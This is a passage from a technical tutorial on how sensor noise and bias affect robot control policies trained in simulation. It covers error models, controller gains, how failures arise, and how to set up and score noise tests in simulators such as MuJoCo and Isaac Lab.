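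*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) uses three kinds of random noise for colour cameras: Gaussian noise; speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter areas; and Poisson noise, which imitates the random arrival of light particles. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simplified rendering also leaves out lens flare, colour fringes and the distortion that occurs when a camera records an image row by row. Unlike white noise, which changes each pixel separately, these effects change many neighbouring pixels together.

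Many manipulation policies receive each object's position and orientation instead of images. A separate program, called a *pose estimator*, calculates these from the images. *Bi-Manual Manipulation and Attachment via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets its simulated noise from real data, with standard deviations of 10 mm in position and 0.025 radians in rotation.

The fingers of a robot hand often hide the object from the camera, which causes errors that a Gaussian model doesn't represent. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* measures these errors by covering parts of stationary objects. Most of the valid position estimates stayed within 1.5 cm of the estimate for the uncovered object, but severe occlusion could cause large errors or make the estimator lose the object.

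The software on the real hand rejects any pose estimate that jumps more than 6 cm between frames and smooths the rest. If the estimator fails, the software repeats the last accepted pose for up to 120 frames, or four seconds at 30 frames per second. These steps remove the worst outliers, but an error in an accepted pose can persist for many time steps. The policy receives errors that are smaller than the estimator's raw errors but less like white noise.

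### Brief and lasting errors of the same size

In *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration*, Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar (2023) compared the effects of white noise and bias. Their simulated robot pushed a box across a table to a target position and orientation, and succeeded if the box came to rest within 0.75 cm and 0.17 radians (about ten degrees) of the target.

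They added two Gaussian errors to the observed positions of the box and the pusher and to the orientation of the box. They drew one error at the start of each episode and kept it until the end, and drew the other anew at every step. The policy, a network with memory, had trained with both kinds at 0.1 cm and 0.02 radians. They tested it for 1,000 episodes at each combination of noise levels, with a time limit of 30 seconds. The success rates were:

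| Per-episode noise | No per-step noise | Per-step 0.1 cm | Per-step 0.3 cm | Per-step 0.45 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 cm | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.3 cm | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| 0.45 cm | 84.5% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 90.6% |

The orientation noise increased with the position noise, to 0.06 radians at 0.3 cm of position noise and 0.09 radians at 0.45 cm. At the highest level, per-step noise alone had no detectable effect on the success rate and raised the average time to reach the target only from 4.9 to 5.4 seconds. Per-episode noise of the same size reduced the success rate to 84.5% and raised the average time to 9.1 seconds.

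Geometry explains much of this loss. If a policy moves the observed box exactly onto the target, the real box misses by the amount of the bias. At 0.3 cm and 0.06 radians, the bias falls within the success tolerance in about 95% of episodes, close to the measured success rate of 95.7%. At 0.45 cm and 0.09 radians, it does so in only about 71%, but the policy succeeded more often than that. It probably kept nudging the box after reaching the observed target, which gave it more chances because an episode ends at the first success.

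This may also explain an odd result in the last row of the table, where adding per-step noise to a large bias raised the success rate from 84.5% to as much as 91.3%. With 1,000 episodes per cell, a gap that big is very unlikely to be due to chance. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues suggest that the varied observations may trigger helpful behaviours.

The policy also succeeded in 97.3% of 75 runs on a real robot arm. However, a motion-capture system tracked the box in those runs, so they are weak evidence about how well the policy would handle the larger biases of an ordinary camera.

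The policies in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* were less prepared for bias. They trained with 1 cm of noise in the object positions, redrawn at every step, but no constant offset. The researchers tested them first with increasing zero-mean noise, then with the baseline noise plus an offset that lasted the whole episode, as a badly calibrated camera might cause. For comparison, they also trained a policy that received only the hand's joint angles.

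When fitting a cap onto a marker, the full policy earned a reward of 1,280 in the main evaluation. It earned 964 with zero-mean noise of 3 cm and 671 with an offset of 3 cm, so the offset roughly doubled the loss of reward, from 25% to 48%. Both scores were still well above the 338 earned by the policy without object sensing. But on the syringe task, with large offsets, the full policy scored lower than the one without object sensing, which receives no object position from the camera and so cannot be misled by a wrong one.

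The size of an error is not enough to predict its effect. A policy that tolerates 3 cm of white noise may fail with a much smaller constant bias, particularly if the bias exceeds the precision the task requires.

### Whether matched noise makes simulation predictive

Measuring a robot's sensor noise and copying it into the simulator might make simulated scores better predictors of real ones. In the 1995 Khepera experiments, the measured noise level gave the best transfer, but that study changed sensor and motor noise together. Later projects have often set simulated noise from measurements. *Bi-Manual Block Assembly via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, does this for the positions and orientations of its blocks. This is a reasonable way to train a policy, but it does not establish that the simulator's scores predict real ones well.

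To check how well simulation predicts real performance, researchers run several policies both in simulation and on a real robot and calculate the correlation between the scores. A Pearson correlation of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* for nine policies that steered a small wheeled robot around obstacles to a target. They scanned a real room in three arrangements, rebuilt it in the simulator, and ran 810 episodes, half of them on the robot.

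With the simulator settings of a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation between success rates in simulation and on the real robot was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One reason was that the policies had learned a shortcut that relied on the simulated robot sliding along walls when it hit them, while the real robot stopped.

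Kadian and colleagues then searched for the settings that gave the highest correlation. They turned sliding on or off and scaled the noise in the robot's movements from zero to its full size, as measured in motion-capture recordings of this type of robot. The best combination, no sliding and no movement noise, raised the correlation to 0.844. The researchers suggest that the measured noise did not improve the predictions because their noise model may not have reflected real conditions.

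This is evidence about action noise, because the search did not vary sensor noise. The improved correlation is also uncertain. With nine policies, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.844 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.97, and Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies. Still, the sliding shortcut had a clear mechanism, and fixing it probably improved the predictions more than a better noise model could have.

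Later studies of robot arms report higher correlations. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated scores for picking up objects had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real tasks. The correlation was 0.91 in *WorldComposer* (2026), which compares four kinds of policy on three tasks. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tracks policies through training. The success rate of one policy, for packing a soft toy, peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had fallen sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the real robot. For some other policies, the simulator predicted the trend but not the actual success rate.

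High correlations like these validate comparisons of overall task performance. A noise test measures only the loss that a particular disturbance causes, and a simulator can predict overall performance well but this loss poorly, or the reverse. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) examines this for three simulators and five *vision-language-action models*, large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The researchers varied the images (blur, contrast and lighting), the scene layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects, and checked whether each simulator ranked the five models in the same order as real trials.

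The average rank correlation was between 0.40 and 0.70, depending on the simulator. In one simulator, VLA-Arena, the ranking of the models matched the real one exactly when the instructions changed, but had zero correlation with it when the images changed. With only five models, individual values are unreliable, because a random ranking would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. In REALM, the best of the three simulators, the average rose from 0.70 to 0.875 after the researchers briefly trained the models further on data from the simulator. *PolaRiS* (2025), which also reports strong correlations, includes a similar training step before its simulated tests.

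The image changes in that comparison were not additive Gaussian noise, and Kadian and colleagues varied noise in the robot's movements. A direct answer would require testing the same policies on real robots with sensors of different quality, and checking whether the simulated loss at each measured noise level predicts the real loss. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a simulator need not match reality exactly for a policy to transfer, provided the policy tolerates the differences. A tester therefore needs accurate models only of the errors that noticeably affect the policy, and can model the rest crudely.

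## How noise passes through a controller and a moving robot

A controller that works best with exact readings can be a poor choice once the readings are noisy. A system with one reading and one action is enough to show this. Suppose a cart should stay at position 0 on a rail. If its position is now x, its position one time step later is

x′ = x + u + w,  u = −k(x + n)

Here u is the distance the controller moves the cart, w is a random push from outside, called a disturbance, and n is the sensor error. Both w and n have mean zero and take new, independent values at every step, with variances σ_w² and σ_n². The controller's *gain*, k, is how much its action changes for a given change in the reading. With a gain of 0.5, the controller moves the cart back by half the measured distance.

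### One reading and one action

Putting the second equation into the first gives x′ = (1 − k)x − kn + w. A fraction 1 − k of the old displacement remains, and the controller adds −k times the sensor error. The three terms are independent, so their variances add. In the long run the variance P of the position stops changing, which means that P = (1 − k)²P + k²σ_n² + σ_w². Solving for P gives

P = (σ_w² + k²σ_n²) / (1 − (1 − k)²)

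for any gain between 0 and 2. Outside that range the cart never settles. With a disturbance of σ_w = 0.1, the variances are:

| Gain k | Exact readings | Sensor noise σ_n = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
| 0.9 | 0.0101 | 0.0428 |
| 0.5 | 0.0133 | 0.0267 |
| 0.39 | 0.0159 | 0.0256 |

With exact readings, a gain of 0.9 beats a gain of 0.5, and a learning algorithm trained on those readings would push the gain towards 1. With noisy readings the order reverses, and the best gain is 0.39. Gains of 0.9 and 0.5 perform equally well at a sensor noise of about 0.08, so a tester who compared them at 0.05 would pick the wrong controller for a robot with a noise of 0.2.

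Stronger disturbances during training also favour higher gains, so they don't fix this. If σ_w rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the noisy case, the best gain rises from 0.39 to 0.75.

A policy that is optimal for its sensor noise can still be fragile in other ways. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler studied a textbook problem in which an unstable system has two state variables and a noisy sensor measures only one. The optimal controller becomes unstable if the motor responds just 0.07% more strongly than expected. They also tried 100,000 random policies and kept the best, a very simple form of reinforcement learning. That policy performed 8% worse than the optimum on the control objective, and a motor 0.6% too strong would destabilize it. Increasing the disturbance made the optimal controller's stability margins even smaller. This extreme example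 was constructed to show that such fragility is possible, so it provides little evidence of how common the problem is.

For the cart, white noise adds k/(2 − k) × σ_n² to the variance, so lowering the gain reduces its effect. But if the sensor has a constant bias b, the cart settles on average at −b for every gain between 0 and 2, and lowering the gain only slows its approach.

### From one gain to a neural network

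A neural network has many readings and many actions, so a whole matrix of gains takes the place of k. This matrix is the *Jacobian* J of the policy. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in action i per unit change in reading j. If π(o) is the action for observation o, a small error ε changes it to

π(o + ε) ≈ π(o) + Jε

When the errors in the readings are independent and each has variance σ², the action errors have a covariance of about σ²JJᵀ. The diagonal entries of this matrix are the variances of the individual actions, and they add up to σ² times the sum of all the squared gains. The off-diagonal entries show which actions err together, for example when an error in the measured body tilt moves both knees. Unlike k, the Jacobian depends on the robot's current state, so the same sensor error can be harmless in one posture and serious in another.

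Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, trained simulated humanoids with and without a penalty on this sum of squared gains. They measured the share of the action signal's energy above 10 hertz, roughly the limit of human motor control. With the same type of network, the penalty reduced that share from 8.8% to 2.1% for walking and from 27.1% to 5.6% for a table-tennis footwork drill. These figures measure jitter, not tolerance of sensor noise, but they suggest that ordinary training leaves gains much higher than the task needs.

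Their explanation differs from the one in the cart example. Exploration noise causes jerky movements during training, and the policy learns to reproduce the ones that happen to earn a high reward.

High gains can also be part of the best solution. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) points out that optimal controllers for physical systems are often "bang-bang", meaning they switch abruptly between extreme actions. Swinging up a pendulum is an example. The Jacobian of such a controller is close to zero in most states and very large near the switching point, where a tiny error can reverse the motor.

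The formula σ²JJᵀ is unreliable for a controller like this because it assumes that the gains stay about the same across the range of the noise. Limits on the action cause a similar problem. If a command is at its maximum, a small change in the reading has no effect, and the policy looks insensitive. For this reason, Malili (2026) left out states with commands near the limit when measuring the sensitivity of robot arm policies in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*.

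### Why speed readings do so much damage

Controllers tend to apply a high gain to speed readings, which also tend to have large errors. The gain is high because a controller has to brake a moving joint before it reaches its target, and how hard it has to brake depends on the joint's speed. Speed readings are exact in a simulator, so nothing in training limits the gain.

The error is large because many robots, including the Mini Pupper and the legged robot in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022), calculate speed from successive angles. On the Mini Pupper, independent angle errors of 0.101 radians become speed errors of about 3.6 radians per second.

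Suppose a policy for this robot has a gain of 0.5 on a joint's angle and 0.05 on its speed. The angle error then changes the commanded angle by about 0.05 radians. The speed error changes it by about 0.18 radians, more than three times as much, even though the gain on speed is smaller.

The two errors also reinforce each other. An angle that reads too high also makes the calculated speed too high, so the policy pulls back too far and brakes too hard at the same moment. The combined error in the command is 0.22 radians, compared with 0.19 if the errors were independent, as they are in a standard test.

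Training settings for other robots show the same imbalance. *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025), a study of humanoid walking, uses a noise range of ±0.01 for joint angles and ±1.5 for joint speeds. Even after the speeds are multiplied by 0.05 before entering the network, their noise is 7.5 times that of the angles.

In *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity* (2021), a noisy turning-rate reading made the jumping robot's policy unstable. A policy trained without that reading learned the task. Removing a reading works only when the remaining readings contain enough information for the task.

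### How the loss grows at low noise

The Jacobian describes the action error at a single step. To find out what noise costs over a whole episode, let R be the return when an error εₜ is added to the reading at each step t, and let G(σ) be the expected value of R when the errors have standard deviation σ. G(σ) is the quantity that a tester estimates by averaging returns. If R changes smoothly with the errors, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

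R ≈ R₀ + Σₜ gₜᵀεₜ + ½ Σₛ Σₜ εₛᵀHₛₜεₜ

Here R₀ is the return without noise, gₜ contains the return's first derivatives with respect to the errors at step t, and Hₛₜ contains the return's second derivatives with respect to the errors at steps s and t.

Taking the average removes most of these terms. The first-order term vanishes because each error has mean zero. An error that raises the return is exactly as likely as the opposite error, which lowers it by the same amount. The terms that pair two different steps vanish because white noise at one step is independent of white noise at another. Writing Hₜ for Hₜₜ, what remains is

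G(σ) ≈ G(0) + (σ²/2) Σₜ tr(Hₜ)

The trace, tr(Hₜ), is the sum of the diagonal entries of Hₜ. It measures how sharply the return curves downward (or upward) as the errors at step t grow, including all their later effects on the robot.

Suppose the cart's reward at each step is −x². A sensor error n displaces the cart by −kn at the next step, and each later step multiplies that displacement by 1 − k. The squared displacements add up to k²n²/(1 − (1 − k)²), so tr(Hₜ) is −1.64 for a gain of 0.9 and −0.67 for a gain of 0.5. At σ = 0.2, the formula gives losses of 0.0327 and 0.0133 per step, equal to the differences between the table's two columns.

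*On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for noise that acts on the robot's motion. For small noise, the expected cost contains only even powers of the noise size. Zero-mean Gaussian errors in the readings are also symmetric, so the next term after σ² is σ⁴.

Doubling a small σ should therefore roughly quadruple the loss. For the same reason, nearly every smooth curve starts out flat, even that of a policy with high gains. Two policies that differ greatly at higher noise may both show no measurable loss in a test at very low noise. The trace can also be positive, in which case a little noise raises the return.

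The same expansion explains why a bias can do much more harm than white noise. If the error is the same at every step, the terms that pair different steps no longer vanish. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, white noise leaves 1,000 second-order terms, while a constant error leaves a million. Some of these may cancel, but the loss is far larger when most have the same sign. For any particular bias, the first-order term also remains, so even a small bias can cause a loss proportional to its size.

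### Why the curve often falls off a cliff

Many measured curves stay almost flat and then drop much more steeply than a σ² curve would. The expansion assumes that a slightly larger error causes a slightly lower return, and a fall breaks this assumption. A robot that sways to the edge of its balance may recover, but if it sways a little further, it falls and loses all the reward it could still have earned.

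Suppose that a robot falls when its lean exceeds a fixed limit, and that noise makes the lean follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation proportional to σ. If the limit is five standard deviations away, the lean exceeds it about once in 1.7 million steps. Doubling σ puts the limit at 2.5 standard deviations, and the lean then exceeds it about once in 80 steps. The robot therefore goes from almost never falling in a 1,000-step episode to almost always falling. As σ approaches zero, the chance of a fall shrinks faster than any power of σ, so a power law can't describe this change.

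In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) calculated this effect for a simple walking model with two rigid legs joined at a hip, which walked down a slope without motors or a controller. The slope varied randomly from step to step around an average of 4 degrees. When its standard deviation was 0.5 degrees, the walker took about 180,000 steps on average before falling. At 1.0 degree, the average was a few hundred steps at most (the paper gives 390 in one place and about 20 in another).

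Over a 60-step trial, those averages correspond to a chance of falling of about 1 in 3,000 at the lower level. At the higher level, the chance is 14% if the average is 390 steps and 95% if it is 20. The noise in this model came from the ground, but sensor noise can also push a walking robot away from its regular gait.

Byl and Tedrake call such walking *metastable* because it can continue for a very long time but will eventually end in a fall. The noise level at which performance drops sharply therefore depends on the episode length. A robot that takes 390 steps on average before falling will usually pass a 60-step test and usually fail a 1,000-step one. In their second model, a wheel of spokes without a rim, most failures came suddenly from ordinary rolling speeds, not after a gradual slowdown. A robot's motion just before a failure may therefore give little warning.

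Losing contact can have the same effect. If a gripper drops an object out of its reach, accurate readings afterwards do not help.

Motor limits are another cause of sudden failure, because a motor at its limit can no longer make the correction that keeps the system stable. Niu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation*, tested a simulated controller that combines a neural network with a fixed control law. The controller calculates a speed from position readings only 0.0001 seconds apart. It completed every case with position noise of up to 0.0001, but with noise of 0.001 it reached its action limit and failed the hardest case.

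The sizes of the gains explain why. Position noise of 0.001 gives a speed error of √2 × 0.001 / 0.0001, or about 14. In the hardest case, the control law multiplies the speed by about 1,000, so the command error has a standard deviation of about 14,000. The limit is 12,000, so noise alone would exceed it about 40% of the time. At the lower noise level, the standard deviation is about 1,400, so the limit is more than eight standard deviations away.

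A task without such limits or irreversible failures may not have a cliff. For example, the cart's loss grows as σ² at every noise level. Averaging over many starting positions can also turn a cliff into a gentler slope, because the noise level at which the robot fails depends on where it starts.

### How errors build up over an episode

Each false action changes the robot's true state, and the change carries over into the next step. Let δₜ be the difference between the robot's state and the state it would have had without noise. For small differences, and a policy that observes the full state,

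δₜ₊₁ = (A + BJ)δₜ + BJεₜ

The matrix A describes how a difference would develop if the actions stayed the same, and B describes how actions change the state. The first term is what remains of earlier errors after the policy has responded to them. The second term is the new error from the latest reading. Mohamed and colleagues derive a recursion for noise in the motion that differs only in its last term.

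The effect of noise depends mostly on whether A + BJ shrinks or enlarges differences. If each step leaves 90% of the previous difference, old errors fade. Independent new errors partly cancel, so they build up to only about 2.3 times the size of a single one, while a constant error builds up to ten times its size. If each step enlarges the difference by 10%, even a single error grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps, unless the robot falls or something else limits the growth first.

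Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this growth in simulated robots. They started a two-legged walker several times from the same posture, changing only the angle of its torso by up to 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps, the runs had clearly diverged. The experiment had no sensor noise, so the small change in starting angle caused the whole difference.

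The *maximal Lyapunov exponent* λ measures this growth. On average, a small difference is multiplied by e^λ at each step, so it grows if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative. With the learning method Dreamer V3, λ was 0.161 when the walker walked, so a small difference doubled about every four steps. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole, two other methods produced policies with negative exponents, so small differences disappeared.

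A robot with a positive exponent can still perform well. The differences between two runs may stay within a limited range, and the robot can walk well in both even if its legs end up at different points in the stride. A lower exponent also does not reliably predict better performance under noise. Young and Pugeault retrained the Dreamer policies with a penalty on diverging trajectories and tested both versions with Gaussian noise on the observations. In a standing task, the exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065, but performance under noise stayed about the same. Performance under noise improved in a pole swing-up task, even though the exponent rose from 0.015 to 0.024.

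The reward partly determines which errors a policy corrects. Young and Pugeault (2026) note in *GIFT* that the usual reward for humanoid walking depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso. Training on this reward does little to make a policy correct differences elsewhere in the body, and these can grow until the robot falls. After further training that rewarded staying close to a successful run in every reading, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003 for policies trained with soft actor-critic, a common method.

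A policy's own movements can also preserve an error in its readings. Malili trained simulated robot arms to imitate human demonstrations, adding Gaussian noise to the object's observed position. The policies learned to rely less on that reading. When picking up a can, one type of policy trained with 12 millimetres of noise responded a quarter as strongly to the object's position as one trained without noise.

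Despite this low sensitivity, a constant error still affected the arms. Malili shifted the observed position by 10 millimetres for the whole episode and measured how far the gripper's aim moved. All 15 policies suitable for the comparison shifted their aim by more than their measured sensitivity predicted, and eight shifted it by almost the full 10 millimetres.

In the demonstrations, people steered the gripper towards the object, so the gripper's position was a good clue to the object's position. When the policy controls the arm, the gripper moves towards the false position, and its position becomes misleading too. The cart settles at −b for much the same reason. Each correction may be small, but they continue until the false reading matches the target.

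### Why some bodies forgive noise

The robot's body determines how much correction it needs. The cart example can include this effect if the displacement grows or shrinks on its own by a factor a at each step, so that x′ = ax + u + w. A value of 0.8 represents a body that returns to its resting position by itself, and 1.2 represents one that tips over unless the controller acts. With the same noise as before (σ_w = 0.1 and σ_n = 0.2), the best gain is 0.25 for the stable body, with a variance of 0.018, and 0.59 for the unstable body, with a variance of 0.038.

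The gap widens as the sensors get noisier. The stable body does not need its sensors, and with a gain of zero its variance is 0.028 however noisy the readings are. The unstable body needs a gain above 0.2 to stay upright, so it has to respond to its readings even when they are poor. With this kind of controller, its variance cannot fall below 0.44σ_n². At a sensor noise of 1.0, that minimum is 0.44, about sixteen times the stable body's variance.

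A standing quadruped resembles the stable body, and a biped resembles the unstable one. If a biped's centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and its feet reach 0.1 metres in front of it, the biped starts to tip forward at a lean of about six degrees and has to take a step. A quadruped with its centre of mass at 0.3 metres and its front feet 0.2 metres ahead can tilt by more than 30 degrees before tipping. An error that misplaces one of the quadruped's legs may therefore only tilt the body, and the policy has time to correct the tilt over the next few readings.

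*STATE-NAV* (2025) offers some support for this picture of bipeds. It compared several measurements from a simulated biped on rough ground with whether the robot fell within the next two steps, and chose the angle between the body and the supporting foot as the signal of instability.

The growth rates that Young and Pugeault measured in 2024 fit the same pattern. With Dreamer V3, the exponent was between 0.13 and 0.17 for the two-legged walker but only 0.034 for the "cheetah", a two-dimensional model with a long horizontal body and one leg at each end. A difference therefore doubles every four to five steps in the walker and every twenty in the cheetah. The walker and the cheetah also perform different tasks, so the body may not explain the whole gap.

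Byl and Tedrake's walkers isolate the body's effect better because they have no controller. With a slope variation of 0.5 degrees, changing only how the mass was distributed along the legs and at the hip reduced the average number of steps before a fall from 180,000 to about 20.

Four legs do not guarantee tolerance, though, because a trotting quadruped often has only two feet on the ground and must balance much as a biped does. Stability may also be of little use if the robot isn't doing its task. In *GIFT*, humanoids trained with another common method, proximal policy optimization, had a low exponent of 0.012 on the walking task but earned a return of 28 out of a possible 1,000. Those trained with soft actor-critic had an exponent of 0.192 and a return of 920.

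## How a noise test is set up and scored

The noise level σ does not fully define a noise test. The tester also has to choose which readings to disturb, where in the robot's software to add the errors, how often to draw them and how to score the episodes. Any of these choices can change which of two policies looks better. In outline, the procedure is:

```
choose a noise size s[i] for each reading i     # 0 if the robot knows it exactly
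for each separately trained policy:
    freeze its weights and its input scaling
    for each multiplier m in 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4:
        for episode e = 1 to N:
            reset the simulator to starting state e
            reset the noise generator to seed e
            repeat until the episode ends:
                o = exact readings from the simulator
                z = fresh draws from N(0, 1), one per reading
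                noisy[i] = o[i] + m * s[i] * z[i]
                action = policy(filter, clip and scale noisy)
                advance the simulator by one control step
                compute reward, success and falls from the true state
            record return, success and episode length
```

The noise level of reading i is m × s[i], so one multiplier raises the noise on all readings together.

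Freezing the weights does not always keep the controller fixed during the test. Many training programs rescale each reading by a running average and standard deviation. If these keep updating during the test, the noise raises the measured standard deviation, and the program then shrinks the useful part of the reading along with the noise.

Some of a policy's inputs are not sensor readings. The example in mjlab's *Observations*, a documentation page for a robot-training toolkit, gives the policy its last action alongside joint angles, joint speeds and body motion. The last action has no sensor error, so its noise size should be zero. Adding noise to one kind of reading at a time shows which sensor the policy depends on most, while adding it to all of them at once is closer to real use.

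### Choosing σ for each reading

The same σ can be severe for one reading and mild for another, as in Duan and colleagues' pole-balancing task. The following values are invented but plausible for a small walking robot. The "usual spread" is the standard deviation of the noise-free reading while the robot walks.

| Reading | Usual spread | σ = 0.1 as a share of the spread | σ equal to 5% of the spread |
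|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.3 rad | 33% | 0.015 rad |
| Joint speed | 4 rad/s | 2.5% | 0.2 rad/s |
| Body height | 0.02 m | 500% | 0.001 m |

With σ = 0.1 for every reading, the body height would seem to jump by ten centimetres at every step, while the speed readings would stay almost exact. If the policy failed, the tester might conclude that it cannot tolerate sensor noise, when the unrealistic height readings alone may have caused the failure.

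If the robot exists, the best choice for s[i] is the measured noise of each sensor. A multiplier of 1 then represents the real robot, and 2 represents a robot with sensors twice as noisy. Without hardware, a tester can use a fixed share of each reading's spread, as Peng and colleagues did for their training noise. All policies should then get the same s[i]. If the tester calculated the spread separately for each policy, a jerky policy whose joint speeds vary twice as much as another's would get twice as much noise in its speed readings.

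Published settings often give a uniform range instead of a standard deviation. A uniform error between −r and r has a standard deviation of r/√3, so the range of ±1.5 radians per second in *Architecture Is All You Need* corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.87 radians per second.

### Where and when to add the noise

Most policies receive scaled readings, so the amount of noise a given σ represents depends on whether the noise is added before or after scaling. Isaac Lab, a toolkit for training robots in simulation, adds noise to a reading before clipping and then scaling it (*Source code for isaaclab.managers.manager_term_cfg*), so a σ of 0.05 on a joint angle is 0.05 radians. The noise function in BEHAVIOR, a simulator for household robots, takes readings already normalized to a range from 0 to 1 (*sensor_noise_base*). A σ of 0.05 would then be 0.15 radians for a joint with a range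 of 3 radians, and half a metre for a depth camera with a range of 10 metres.

The test result also depends on whether the noise is added before or after any filter. Suppose the robot's software smooths each reading by adding 20% of the new value to 80% of the previous smoothed value. This reduces the standard deviation of white noise to a third. If the tester adds the noise after this filter, the policy receives three times as much noise as it would on the robot. robosuite's *Sensors*, a page from a toolkit for robot arms, describes the realistic order, which is to corrupt the true value and then filter it.

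When the simulated filter represents the sensor's own slow physical response, electronic noise is added after the filter, because the electronics read a signal that the sensor has already smoothed. Genesis World's *Sensor Pipeline* uses this order. If the robot calculates joint speeds from joint angles, the tester should add noise to the angles and have the robot calculate the speeds from those noisy angles.

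Some policies receive the last few readings as well as the current one. mjlab adds the noise before it stores a reading, so an old reading keeps its original error. If a tester instead adds fresh noise to all the readings at every step, the error in each old reading keeps changing, which does not happen on a robot that stores its measurements.

How often the noise is drawn also affects the test's severity. A policy running at 50 steps per second gets five readings in a tenth of a second, and one running at 200 gets twenty. The averages of those readings have standard errors of 0.45σ and 0.22σ, so the faster policy faces a milder test at the same σ. If its sensor really measures only 50 times per second, the tester should draw a new error only when a new measurement arrives. Bias, which lasts a whole episode, needs a separate sweep.

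Like the reward, the decision to end an episode should depend on the true state. Suppose a simulator registers a fall when the robot's torso drops below 0.70 metres, and the robot walks with its torso at 0.85 metres. If the check used a height reading with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05 metres, it would register a false fall about once in 740 steps. About three-quarters of all 1,000-step episodes would then end early even if the robot never fell. The exception is a safety stop that the real robot triggers from its own sensors, which is part of the controller and so should receive the noisy readings.

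### Noise settings in simulators

The physics simulator MuJoCo no longer adds sensor noise itself. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), its developers removed the feature in April 2024 because users could not seed the random generator and sampling on several threads would have made runs impossible to reproduce. They also considered noise the user's responsibility and knew of nobody who used the feature. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* still lists a noise setting for each type of sensor, but it only stores a number for the user's own code. A tester who enters 0.1 and does nothing else will get exact readings and may wrongly conclude that noise does not affect the policy. Since February 2026, MuJoCo has been able to delay sensor readings and to sample sensors less often than it updates the physics.

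robosuite's *Sim-to-Real Transfer* calls MuJoCo's noise-free, delay-free default often unrealistic. robosuite, which runs on MuJoCo, therefore gives each reading its own noise function, filter, sampling rate and delay. Users can change these while the program runs, so a tester can step through a noise sweep without rebuilding the simulation.

Isaac Lab has built-in options for constant, uniform and Gaussian noise, and a model that draws a new bias at each reset. *Source code for isaaclab.utils.noise.noise_cfg* sets the default standard deviation of the Gaussian option to 1.0, which for a joint angle is 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. A separate switch turns noise on for a whole group of readings. It is off by default, and noise settings have no effect until the user turns it on. mjlab has the same switch, and its documentation recommends turning noise on for the policy and off for the *critic*,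 a second network that estimates future reward during training and is not used in the test.

The *sdf::SDF_VERSION_NAMESPACE::Noise Class Reference* for Gazebo, a robot simulator, describes a more detailed error model. Users can set a random bias and a slowly varying bias, and control how quickly the second one changes.

safe-control-gym, a toolkit from the University of Toronto, can disturb the observations, the actions or the dynamics. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, used it to apply white noise, sudden steps, short impulses and repeating waves to a cart balancing a pole. Glossop adjusted the range of each sweep by hand, from levels with little effect up to levels where the controllers failed.

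With any of these tools, a tester can check the settings by recording the exact and noisy readings for a few thousand steps. The standard deviation of their difference should match the intended σ.

### Scores

Suppose two policies produce these invented results in a sweep of joint-angle noise:

| σ (rad) | Return, A | Return, B | Relative loss, A | Relative loss, B | Success, A | Success, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
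| 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 0% | 0% | 98% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 950 | 594 | 5% | 1% | 96% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 800 | 570 | 20% | 5% | 85% | 78% |
| 0.15 | 600 | 540 | 40% | 10% | 60% | 72% |
| 0.20 | 400 | 480 | 60% | 20% | 30% | 62% |

The *return at each σ* is the average J(σ) defined earlier, and the *relative loss* is (J(0) − J(σ)) / |J(0)|. At σ = 0.10, policy A has the higher return, but policy B loses a smaller share of its lower noise-free return. Someone choosing a policy for a robot with this much noise should prefer A, because the return under that noise matters more than the size of the drop. The relative loss is more useful for studying which training methods make policies less sensitive to noise.

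Relative loss also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. The 100-step puck-pushing task gave −1 for each step spent away from the target. Suppose noise increases the number of those steps from 40 to 60. The return then falls from −40 to −60, a loss of 50%. If the reward were instead 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, the same behaviour would lower the return from 60 to 40, a loss of 33%.

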